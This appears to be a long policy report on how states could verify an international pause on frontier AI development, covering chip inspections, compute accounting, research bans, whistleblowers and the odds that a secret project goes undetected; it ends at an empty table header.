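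A state might in theory train a model without AI chips by linking ordinary computers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the Plan A team estimates that training one frontier model this way would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Even the Chinese government could not secretly use that many. The share needed would fall, making the project easier to hide, if better algorithms reduced the compute needed or an AI-driven economic boom multiplied the number of consumer devices.

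### Inspecting declared sites

Inspectors could start work in declared data centres without any new technology. Scher and Thiergart would have them visit each site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Plan A would first move almost all chips to licensed sites that the other country's auditors could enter. That would leave fewer places to watch, but it would be an enormous construction and removal job.

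Countries would have a reason to accept inspectors if that were the only way to keep their chips. *Article VII* of If Anyone Builds It's proposed treaty compares this bargain to nuclear law, which lets countries without nuclear weapons have nuclear materials and facilities if international inspectors can confirm that the use is peaceful.

To follow up a suspicion about an undeclared building, inspectors would also need the right to visit places the host had not offered to show them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand such visits at short notice, and the host cannot refuse. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years in force, apparently because governments found it too confrontational or feared the embarrassment of finding nothing. A pause might therefore work better if inspectors routinely made a fixed number of short-notice visits every year, so that asking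 for one did not amount to an accusation.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

Inspectors can easily confirm that chips are switched off, but confirming that active chips are doing only permitted work is much harder. Most proposals would allow inference (running a finished model to answer users) but forbid or restrict training, and the same chips can do both.

One approach is to limit the data that moves between chips, because training requires far more of it than inference does. Inspectors could remove the fast connections between racks (the cabinets that hold the chips) and limit the slower ones. By one rough estimate, 10 megabytes a second for each rack would be enough for inference. At that speed, one full set of updates for a model with a trillion internal numbers would take more than a day to send, and a training run needs many thousands of these sets. Scher and Thiergart think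 inspectors could apply a limit like this with minor changes to existing technology and without seeing any code. The weakness is again that some training methods send data between chips only rarely. On the same rough figures, a violator using these methods might train only about ten times more slowly than normal.

Suppose that 0.1% of the world's compute is hidden and the rest is in declared sites. Limits at the declared sites would have to make forbidden training 1,000 times slower before all those sites together were only about as useful to a violator as the hidden chips. A tenfold slowdown would not be nearly enough, because the declared sites would still be 100 times as useful. Weak checks on declared chips could therefore do more damage than a failure to find the hidden ones, at least if a government controlled a large share of the declared chips and was willing to misuse them.

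A second approach is to account for the chips' time. A data centre registers every job, inspectors rerun a sample to check the records, and the operator shows that the unaccounted time is too short for a forbidden run. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If it can account for all but 100,000 of them, or 1.4%, the remainder is too little for a run at the draft treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes about 270,000 chip-hours. But a run at the treaty's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP takes only about 2,700 chip-hours, so enforcing lower limits requires more exact accounts.

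These checks take little work because inspectors can rerun a random sample of jobs. If one job in 1,000 is false, rerunning 5,000 gives them a better than 99% chance of catching at least one false job. To compare results, they need software that gives exactly the same answer each time, which AI software often does not. The AI companies DeepSeek and Thinking Machines already use such software in their own training. DeepSeek reports little loss of speed, and Thinking Machines reports a loss of about 5%.

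Agreeing on whose computer should rerun the jobs is harder. The host will worry that a computer owned by the inspectors could leak its models, algorithms and users' private data, but the inspectors can't be sure what program a computer owned by the host is running. In 2026 Daniel Reuter and colleagues proposed a way to use the host's computer. The host commits in advance to a fixed model and fixed code, and must then be able to reproduce any output from a small input and a small amount of computation. An input of a million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, is only about two megabytes. To reproduce the result of even a small training run, the host would have to exceed the limits on data and computation by a factor of about a million. The method looks promising, but outside researchers are still working out whether it succeeds.

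Another possibility is zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computer performed a calculation correctly and reveal nothing else about it. In one researcher's experiments in 2026, with very small models, producing a proof took more than a million times as long as the calculation. The researcher argued that this might be practical if inspectors asked for proof of only one token in a billion, because the proofs would then use about 0.1% of the site's compute. Specialists consulted by a member of the Plan A team estimated that the proofs would need several orders of magnitude more compute, because they think each proof would also have to cover the text before the token, but the disagreement has not been resolved.

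### What is ready

Baker and colleagues combine these tools in a scheme with six layers. The first is security features inside the chips. The second uses network taps to compare the data passing between chips with the declared work. The third uses sensors to measure physical quantities such as power use, to check that the declared work adds up to the expected total. The other three, which depend on people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Intelligence is the only layer a state can rely on without the other state's cooperation.

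Each of the six layers, if fully built, is meant to verify compliance by itself, so a violator would have to defeat them all. The three that depend on people are nearly ready, but it is uncertain how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the other three until researchers make substantial progress. Their scheme covers only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, which are far larger than the smallest runs the draft treaty would control.

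Forecasts vary on how long the missing equipment would take to develop. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of a secure monitoring processor in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips, though they expected most other methods to need years of research. Alexander, who has recommended grants to groups that build such technology, estimates that the equipment in Plan A would take one to two years. Trials in 2026 were still at an early stage. Amodo Design, which piloted network taps on a single rack, also tested a way to prove that a rack's memory has been wiped, which would stop a violator from gradually building up a forbidden model there. Wiping took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. One of the method's supporters thinks removing the storage drives from the racks would cut the time to less than an hour.

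None of these trials involved a government trying hard to cheat. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends a red team, a group that tries to defeat the equipment. The team would have authority over the test plan and would have to publish both its failed and successful attempts. Until such tests are done, claims about reliability rest mostly on the judgement of the people who design the systems. If a pause began in early 2027, the parties would have to depend on counting, cameras, switched-off chips and limits on connections, and accept either more intrusion or less use of their chips than they would like.

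### How much could stay hidden?

The published estimates measure different things. The conversions between chips and shares in this table use Plan A's figure of 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, except in the last row.

| Source of the estimate | H100-equivalents | Share of world compute | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 10,000 to 500,000 | 0.005–0.25% | Chips that escape monitoring under the draft treaty |
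| Plan A, 80% interval | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1–1.4% | Chips that China could divert, starting a year before the deal |
| Plan A, median | 1.5 million | 0.75% | The same diversion, before allowing for later detection |
| Plan A, one branch of the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% | Chips held by a secret project |
| Astral Codex Ten | 3 million | 1.5% | Chips that the parties fail to trace |
| Epoch AI | 660,000 | 3% at the end of 2025 | Chips smuggled into China |

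The first row is a guess. Its author writes that nobody knows the true number, and expects it to fall as hidden chips wear out. Even the low end of the range, 10,000 H100s, could complete a training run at the draft treaty's upper limit in little more than a day.

The next two rows are based on a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* that covers covert projects. Its 80% interval assumes that both sides are competent, that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal, that the United States carries out Plan A's policies well, and that American officials never get unambiguous evidence of a violation. The United States might still strongly suspect a diversion that falls within the interval.

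Discussions of Plan A use the number 1.5 for two different quantities. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.75% of the assumed stock, while Alexander's figure is 1.5% of existing chips, or about three million. His figure is just above the top of the 80% interval, so he was probably rounding up a cautious case rather than reporting the median. If so, the two figures are compatible, but anyone who treats his 1.5% as the central estimate will overstate that estimate by a factor of two.

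Epoch AI has firmer evidence on a different question, how much compute has been smuggled into China. It estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and news reports accounted for nearly 300,000 of the H100-equivalents. In the largest case, an American indictment alleges that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of equipment.

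Epoch AI estimated its total in two ways. It first extrapolated from known cases of diversion, assuming that investigators had discovered about a quarter of the trade, though the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. This gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell, which gave about 700,000. The agreement is reassuring, but both calculations relied on some of the same cases. Earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk were somewhat lower but within Epoch AI's margins of error.

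These figures show what American investigators miss when they have no access to China and when selling the chips there is legal. Inspectors under a pause ought to find more. But most of the smugglers were businesses that needed to advertise for customers, which a government running a secret project would not have to do. Beijing may also know about the smuggled chips, and could declare them when the pause began. It would be more likely to do so if Washington promised in advance not to demand them back.

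Most of these estimates concern Chinese cheating, but if inspections were equally accurate in both countries, China would have more to fear from American cheating. If the United States held 80% of AI chips and China held 8% before a deal, as in Plan A, inspectors who accounted for 99% of each country's chips would miss 160,000 H100-equivalents in China and 1.6 million in the United States. The missed American chips would equal a tenth of China's entire stock. China could therefore reasonably ask American companies for more exact accounts than it was willing to provide itself, which American negotiators would probably find hard to accept.

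## Could states find forbidden research that needs few chips?

Counting chips would not stop people from looking for better algorithms, because much of that research needs very few chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute was used to develop them. About half needed no more than the capacity of eight H100s, which cost about $250,000 at mid-2025 prices. With cooling, eight H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, so neither satellites nor electricity records would reveal them.

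### How few chips does an idea need?

For each innovation, Barnett took the paper that introduced it, added up the operations in the reported experiments and noted which chips the researchers had used. The Transformer experiments ran on one machine with eight Nvidia P100s, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute, in many cases because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Some of these still took many chips to test. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training among chips, was tested on the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

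The draft treaty would let anyone keep a cluster of up to 16 H100s without monitoring. MIRI, the institute that wrote it, concedes that about two-thirds of the innovations studied by Barnett, who co-wrote the treaty, needed less than that. The treaty's chip controls alone would therefore have blocked only about a third of them, which supports its ban on research.

The study probably understates how much compute the innovations took. Papers seldom report failed experiments, and other researchers often ran the larger tests that showed an idea was worth using. Barnett also had to leave out the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and covered only pretraining. But the inventors had plenty of chips and little reason to use them sparingly, so a secret team might manage with fewer.

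The median amount of hardware used to develop an innovation also roughly doubled each year, and on that trend it would reach about 1,000 H100s in 2028. Scher and colleagues think investigators could find a cluster of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult. Small experiments should therefore remain hard to detect, but a team trying to keep up with the frontier might need a cluster large enough for investigators to find.

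### Finding an idea and using it

Many of the biggest advances are worthwhile only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) removed improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same score. Most of the improvements had each cut the compute required by less than half. All of them together, including the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, had cut it about eightfold.

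They then extrapolated to the scale of 2023 training runs, where two changes accounted for 88% of the improvement they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. These were the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. The exact share is uncertain because the experiments used models thousands of times smaller than those at the frontier, but the pattern was clear even within the range they tested.

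The Transformer's inventors needed only eight chips, of a kind now outdated, but the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. A secret team could likewise make a discovery but lack the chips to exploit it. People in the industry report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so the team might not even recognise its discovery.

A team in that position would be tempted to use a declared data centre, where inspectors could look for its methods. The draft treaty requires developers to submit code, and an unfamiliar technique in it would suggest that somebody had been doing forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) rates this check as especially valuable. The check would not detect a government that had both a secret research team and a large hidden cluster.

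Past research may also be a poor guide to research under a pause. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have produced methods suited to large runs because their compute was growing. If a pause froze the number of chips, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that work on small clusters.

A different kind of AI might need much less compute. People learn from far less data than current models do, and Scher and colleagues take this as a sign that much more efficient algorithms exist. A commenter on *additional research for plan a* estimated that a human brain computes at one petaFLOP per second, about as fast as a single H100. Such estimates are very uncertain, and nobody knows how to write such an algorithm. But a few people with ordinary computers could work on it, and they would be harder to find than any other violators.

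### Looking for people

Investigators who can't find the chips can look for the researchers. Scher's paper lists 28 mechanisms that could help enforce a research ban. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve are for monitoring declared laboratories, and the rest are for checking declared chips or keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways of finding a secret project.

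A whistleblower programme must give people a safe way to report and a good reason to do so. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives 10–30% of the penalties it collects to people who expose financial fraud, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret government laboratory would pay no penalties, so the parties to a pause would have to fund the rewards themselves.

Protection matters more than money to whistleblowers whose employer is a state. The draft treaty would void confidentiality agreements that forbid reporting and treat retaliation as a violation in itself. It would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, since a scientist whose children were still in the country would be unlikely to talk. The United States has made similar offers. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law provided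 up to 750 visas for weapons scientists from the former Soviet Union.

Whistleblowers would be much more likely to expose a large project than a small one. If each person who knows about a project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, then a project known to 300 people would have about a 78% chance of exposure within the year, while one known to 20 would have about a 10% chance. A government could lower both figures by choosing loyal staff and isolating them. Whistleblowing would probably expose American cheating more readily than Chinese cheating, because American researchers can turn to a free press and independent courts.

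Intelligence agencies could begin by watching the people most able to do the research. They could intercept messages, follow payments for chip rentals and notice when several specialists left their jobs around the same time. The draft treaty would have the parties track the employment of people who used to do restricted research. An international centre founded in 1994 paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work, which gave them less reason to sell their skills and kept them in contact with foreign colleagues. A pause that put AI researchers out of work would give them a similar reason to sell theirs.

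American and Chinese officials could also interview those researchers. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Under the draft treaty, an official from the researcher's own country could sit in to prevent mistreatment, though a frightened researcher would be unlikely to speak freely in front of that official. Scher also lists lie detectors, which the CIA and the National Security Agency use on all their staff. But scientists have not established that lie detectors work, so a failed test should at most prompt further enquiries.

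Syria shows how much depends on the government's cooperation. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and promised to give up its whole stockpile, but inspectors came to believe that its declaration was incomplete. Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* reports that they discovered some of the missing weapons after President Bashar al-Assad lost power in 2024. The OPCW (2026), which enforces the convention, says its staff have visited 20 locations since March 2025, interviewed experts from the weapons programme and collected about 6,000 documents. The new authorities handed over more than 50,000 further pages. Interviews and paper records can reveal a great deal, but in Syria that took more than a decade and a change of regime. Inspectors looking for a forbidden algorithm would have only notes and files to find, without the residues they can sample when looking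 for chemical weapons.

### Inspections at short notice

Research tends to leave notes and files, because people need to record what they have tried. An unannounced search could find these records. The nearest precedent for such a search is the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection, which, as Scher notes, no member has ever used.

The draft treaty adapts the idea. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. That precaution matters because a van could carry two servers holding 16 H100s. Each country would have to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year.

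However, the treaty's executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. The United States or China could therefore veto a search of its own territory, so the procedure would be weakest against the two governments most able to run a secret project. Scher's later paper suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could issue warrants instead. A judge would be harder to block than a council, and could keep the request secret from officials who might warn the suspects.

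### Inside the declared laboratories

Companies that used to train frontier models would still employ many of the best researchers. MIRI imagines OpenAI only building products from existing models, with a few American and Chinese auditors on site to confirm that it does nothing else. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But a reactor does the same thing every day, while an auditor in a software company would have to tell a forbidden experiment from ordinary product work.

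AI Frontiers proposes giving inspectors much wider access, which it calls whole-lab inspection. They could read a company's internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change anything, and could question staff at their desks. Most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, so much of the equipment is in place. Inspectors would use AI agents to search the records and would check the jobs that used the most compute. This should work well for detecting a large training run. But Barnett's evidence suggests a valuable experiment could be one of the company's smallest jobs, so inspectors would have to read the code as well.

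An AI system could do most of that reading. In Scher's version, it would screen all the code, experiment logs and research documents at a declared laboratory and report only whether something broke the rules. Inspectors might learn that a file contained a new training algorithm without seeing how the algorithm worked. Programmers already use AI tools to check code for bugs and security flaws. The parties to a pause would also have to make sure the company submitted all its code, and that nobody had tricked the reviewing system or trained it to overlook violations.

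Companies could also have at least five employees from different departments sign regular statements that no forbidden research was under way. American law already makes chief executives certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for lying. Scher thinks a competent violator would easily get around such statements. But they would cost little, and a company doing forbidden research would have to deceive more of its staff or ask more of them to lie.

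### How many people would states have to watch?

Scher and colleagues give estimates for several groups, from the people who matter most to everyone who might conceivably contribute.

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff of the leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
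| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Several million to tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 comes from adding up the 2,708 contributors named for six major models and allowing for companies that don't publish contributor lists. The smallest group is harder to define. David Luan, then head of Amazon's advanced AI research lab, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge amount of compute to develop a frontier model. Scher's later paper treats tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure.

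Scher, a researcher at MIRI, guesses that if the top 500 people stopped, algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate. If algorithms now improve threefold each year, as the treaty assumes, it would then take more than 12 years, instead of just over four, for training runs too small to report to match runs large enough to be forbidden. Scher expects a criminal ban to have a larger effect, because most people and investors obey the law, and guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Both guesses are informal, but they suggest that a ban could slow research a great deal without anyone watching millions of programmers, mainly because most researchers would rather keep a legal job.

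A government's own criminal law would not deter it from running a secret project. It could recruit from the short list, and rival agencies would then have to notice that those people were missing or had changed jobs. It could also train new researchers, who would not be on any list.

### When AI systems do the research

These plans work best while progress depends on a small number of people. In arguing for optimism, MIRI assumed that AI systems were not yet driving AI research, and it saw the chance that they soon would as a main reason to sign an agreement early. Scher now expects AI to be doing a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

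A secret project today needs both experts and chips, but Scher argues that it will need only chips once AI systems can do the research themselves. Twenty people might then supervise work that used to take 300, which would leave far fewer potential whistleblowers and no suspicious wave of resignations. The AI systems doing the research would be easy to copy, and smaller ones might run on consumer hardware.

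AI systems also have no right to privacy, so inspectors could examine everything they do without the objections that monitoring people would raise. At declared sites, software could scan users' requests to AI models and the models' answers for signs of forbidden research. Chips might also be restricted to running approved models that either cannot do such research or refuse to. But software companies have a poor record of preventing people from running unapproved files, and nobody can yet prove that a model lacks a particular ability. None of these checks would cover models running on hidden chips. Developers and governments could help by keeping models capable of AI research from spreading before a pause begins, because a model that thousands of people have downloaded cannot be recalled.

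### What would the monitoring cost?

A ban on research would restrict what scientists may say as well as what they may build. Under the draft treaty, parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. American law already treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

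AI research would be harder to restrict than bomb design because methods for training a dangerous model may also improve a medical one. MIRI admits that it does not yet have a good working definition of the research it wants to restrict. Without one, cautious universities might abandon legal projects, and officials would have wide discretion over whom to investigate. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea, but defend these as a necessary exception.

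Plan A would restrict researchers less but expose far more of the public's use of AI. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan's monitoring equipment would let governments read almost all requests to AI systems, which people would be using for business, politics and personal advice. Companies could promise to keep no records for some users, but only for older or weaker models running on 100,000 H100-equivalents, roughly one-millionth of the permitted total of about 100 billion. One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, but accepted that the two governments might drop the privacy rules and keep the rest.

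Any government could use such a system against its critics. A register of AI researchers and their jobs would help a regime punish dissenting scientists, and Scher warns of political repression and the suppression of legitimate work. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, since it could leave superintelligence under the control of one to ten people. That is a strong argument against continuing to race, but it doesn't help in choosing between a more intrusive pause and a less intrusive one.

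The methods vary widely in how much they intrude on privacy and expose trade secrets. A whistleblower programme requires no surveillance of people who have done nothing wrong, and AI code review can keep most trade secrets from foreign inspectors. Whole-lab inspection would give a rival state's officials access to employees' messages and nearly all of the company's knowledge. The parties would do well to start with the less intrusive methods and use the others only at organisations that recently did frontier research.

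### What if researchers had to publish everything?

Plan A proposes the opposite of secrecy, which it calls total research transparency. Training and experiments would take place in special research data centres, and a public record would show everything that went in or out. The models and some of the data would stay locked away, and no person could view them directly. Anyone could request the code, or pay for time on the chips to run experiments on the latest models.

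The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* predicts that this would make cheating at declared sites much harder. A company might learn to outwit a small team of government auditors, but it could not predict every analysis that academics and competitors would run on its logs. The plan also predicts that companies would be less tempted to develop neuralese, because each could see that no competitor was doing so.

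Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, supports the idea on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had just spent months helping to assess the risk that AI companies would lose control of their systems. METR had to justify each question in advance, company lawyers reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove anything before publication. For months only a few METR employees could discuss the full evidence. When they could finally talk to other experts, they learned of considerations the team had missed.

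Cotra argues that under full transparency, outsiders would not have to know in advance which facts would matter. Governments could also write simpler rules, because competitors would notice when a company obeyed the wording of a rule but broke its spirit. She acknowledges that the companies would lose enormously valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects governments to settle for a more limited system based on independent auditors.

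Even with full transparency, American and Chinese regulators would decide which lines of research to ban. Séb Krier, a critic of Plan A, objected that a small elite would decide what scientists may study. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* accepts that regulators would ban the most dangerous research, but points out that anyone could examine the evidence behind a ban. That would make a bad decision easier to challenge, though scientists would still have to obey it.

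Publication would also give secret projects new methods. To limit the damage, Plan A proposes steering companies towards advances that are harder to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks, or that work only on very large clusters. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, many published methods would be of little use to a team with eight chips, but much more useful to a government with a million hidden chips.

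Publication also wouldn't expose a secret team, since such a team would publish nothing. Plan A accepts this weakness because it is more concerned about regulators approving something dangerous than about secret projects. This choice makes sense while the parties keep developing AI, because regulators then have many risky decisions to make. Under a strict halt, regulators would have few new models to approve, so publishing new methods would bring much less benefit, while still helping anyone who had hidden enough chips to use them.

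## How far could a secret project get before it was found?

Some chips and researchers would probably escape any inspection system, so a pause has to hold even if a secret project uses them. To reach superintelligence first, the project would have to advance fast enough and stay hidden long enough. In the branch of the Plan A scenario where China attempts this, the AI Futures Project puts China's chance of doing both at "less than 10%".

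### How fast could it advance?

The scenario gives the Chinese project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat fewer than Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. The world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them do AI research, so the project has one chip for every 200 in open research. Astral Codex Ten assumes a larger hidden share, 1.5% of all chips, and still reports that an intelligence explosion would take "somewhere north of a decade".

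In the scenario, the pause takes full effect in early 2030, when superintelligence would otherwise be about a year away, yet the secret project seems to need until about 2044. One baffled reader asked why one year's work should take more than ten years, especially when nearly every new method would be published along the way under Plan A.

One author replied that compute drives much of AI progress, and the secret project has very little of it. The missing year would also contain more research than an ordinary year, because in an unrestrained race, AI systems running on tens of millions of chips would do the work and run far more experiments than today's laboratories can.

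A rough calculation shows how the answer could be right. One author estimates that even a competent secret project would have at most a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. Under the Plan A team's rule, ten times the compute makes work go five times faster. If the rule also holds when compute is reduced, which it may, a project with a thirtieth of the compute would need about 11 years to do one year's work. The last column of the table uses the scenario's ratio of one chip to 200.

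| Speed-up from ten times the compute | Time to do one year's work with 1/30 of the compute | With 1/200 of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3 years | 5 years |
| Threefold | 5 years | 13 years |
| Fivefold | 11 years | 41 years |

The team's model is more detailed, and its rule may not hold for a project this small. But the table shows how much depends on the speed-up, which nobody has measured. A weak speed-up made the overhang look less dangerous, but it makes a secret project look more dangerous, because a shortage of chips would slow the project less. It would be inconsistent to assume a weak speed-up when assessing the overhang and a strong one when assessing a secret project.

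Under the fivefold rule, a project with three times as many hidden chips would finish in about five years instead of 11. Over 11 years, many of the smaller project's original chips would wear out, and buying replacements would give investigators another chance to notice it.

The same reader doubted that the project would have to start from the models of 2030. Under Plan A, huge numbers of AI systems as capable as top human experts would be doing ordinary work worldwide by the mid-2030s. The authors answer that software would monitor what people asked these systems to do, so a secret project would struggle to use them for forbidden research unnoticed. Stealing a copy would also be difficult. Astral Codex Ten describes data centres with outside connections so slow that sending out a model would take decades, and guards who search everyone for USB drives.

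Those precautions matter because a single theft could remove most of the decade that the plan relies on. Under the fivefold rule, a project with a stolen expert-level model and a thirtieth of the compute would need less than two years for the last step to superintelligence, which takes two months in Plan A's unrestrained race. The reader's dates for the secret project imply about one year, with expert-level AI in 2043 and superintelligence in 2044.

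### Leaked methods and automated research

Leaked algorithms would help a secret project more slowly than a stolen model would. Running at full speed for a year, 500,000 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁸ operations. This is about 160 times as many as the largest training runs at the start of Plan A, but only one six-thousandth of the 10³² projected in the plan for 2035. Better algorithms would narrow the gap by letting the same chips achieve more.

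If methods improved threefold every year and all of them leaked, the hidden chips could match a 10³² run after about eight years. It would take about 12 years at the 67% leakage the team expects from near-total publication, and 57 years at the 14% it expects from sealed data centres. These estimates leave out the project's own discoveries, which would shorten the times. They also assume legal research continues at its recent pace, but Plan A would nearly stop it, leaving much less to leak.

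Better evidence of how much AI speeds up this kind of research appeared in the autumn of 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data. A small team studied the performance of released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

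The doubling is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, but many real research tasks lack them. METR depends on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), but Anthropic controlled what it could publish and redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

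Plan A's 11-year estimate already assumes that AI systems do most of the research in an intelligence explosion, so halving it because research at Anthropic now goes twice as fast would count the same effect twice. Anthropic also has far more chips for running AI researchers and their experiments than the owner of a hidden cluster could spare.

The finding matters more for where a secret project would start. One Plan A author considers secret projects much more worrying if the deal begins deep in an intelligence explosion, and in the scenario it begins a year before AI can fully automate coding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges progress to be several months ahead of the team's earlier AI 2027 scenario and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. If a pause began when superintelligence was six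 months away instead of a year, the secret project's 11 years would shrink to between five and six.

Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently thinks that its experience of automating research would be useful to a rival. A spy who obtained that experience would give a secret project what it most needs, a way to get more research out of few people.

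### How the chance of discovery adds up

A secret project that needs ten years has to avoid discovery in every one of them. If the chance of discovery is 30% each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years, then 70% of projects are still secret after one year, 49% after two, and about 3% (0.7¹⁰) after ten. If the chance is 10% each year, about 35% are still secret after ten years.

| Chance of discovery each year | Still hidden after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
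|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94% | 86% | 74% | 63% |
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 21% |
| 30% | 49% | 17% | 3% | 0.5% |

The chances of discovery in different years are not independent, mainly because some projects are better hidden than others. If half of all projects are careless and face a 30% chance of discovery each year, while the other half are careful and face 3%, the average chance in the first year is 16.5%. If every project faced that average chance every year, about 16% would go undiscovered for ten years. In the mixed group, about 38% would, and nearly all of those would be careful projects. A decade without a discovery might therefore mean that there are no secret projects, or that any remaining ones are well hidden.

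Detection methods can also fail together. If a government has captured its rival's best informant, or learned which buildings the satellites watch, the rival may search the wrong places year after year, and ten annual searches that miss the same places are little more likely to find the project than one.

The risk of discovery would also change over the life of the project. It would probably be highest near the beginning, when officials were diverting chips, fitting out buildings and recruiting staff. Plan A predicts that the risk will rise again later, as lie detectors and verification equipment improve, and that by 2040 the parties could be very confident that no secret project existed. That forecast depends on equipment that nobody has built yet. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that detection tends to improve in bursts after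 a crisis, while commercial technology steadily makes concealment easier. The chance of discovery could therefore fall between crises.

Discovery can be gradual. Analysts may suspect a project for years before they can prove it exists, and ministers may doubt the analysts. For a pause, the important date is when other governments become confident enough to act.

### Speed and secrecy together

One of Plan A's authors puts the chance that a secret project reaches expert-level AI undetected before 2040 at about 10%. That could be a 20% chance of being fast enough multiplied by a 50% chance of staying hidden, or a 50% chance of being fast enough multiplied by a 20% chance of staying hidden. In the first case, the parties are relying mostly on the shortage of chips, so a stolen model would be a disaster. In the second, they are relying more on spies and inspectors, so a cut in the intelligence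 budget might do as much harm.

The faster a secret project could finish, the better detection would have to be. To keep the chance of a project finishing undetected below 10%, other governments would need an annual chance of discovering it of about 19% if it took 11 years, 37% if it took five, and 68% if it took two. No plausible inspection system would reliably find two-thirds of well-hidden projects every year, so the parties to a pause have to prevent a two-year project from becoming possible.

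Uncertainty about how long a project will take also helps the cheat. Suppose a project is equally likely to need five years or 15, and faces a 30% chance of discovery each year. Its chance of finishing undetected is about 9%, three times the chance for a project certain to need ten years. Almost all of that 9% comes from the five-year case, so a forecast based only on the average time would underestimate the chance of success.

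The AI Futures Project concludes from its low estimate that a secret project would not be worth starting. One reader of its announcement objected that China would gain from the agreement even if its secret project failed, because slowing America could itself be the aim. But China would get that slowdown without cheating, so the objection shows only that China might like the deal. A better reason to hide chips is insurance against the deal's collapse, and some governments might cheat for that reason alone. Plan A puts the chance that the deal collapses or seriously weakens at about even, and after a collapse a government with a hidden laboratory would restart with a head start.

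### The record of hidden weapons programmes

States have hidden large and dangerous projects before, sometimes for a long time. The dates in this table are approximate, because programmes often began in stages and intelligence agencies seldom reveal when they first learned of them.

| Programme | Began | Exposed | Years hidden | Size | How others found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
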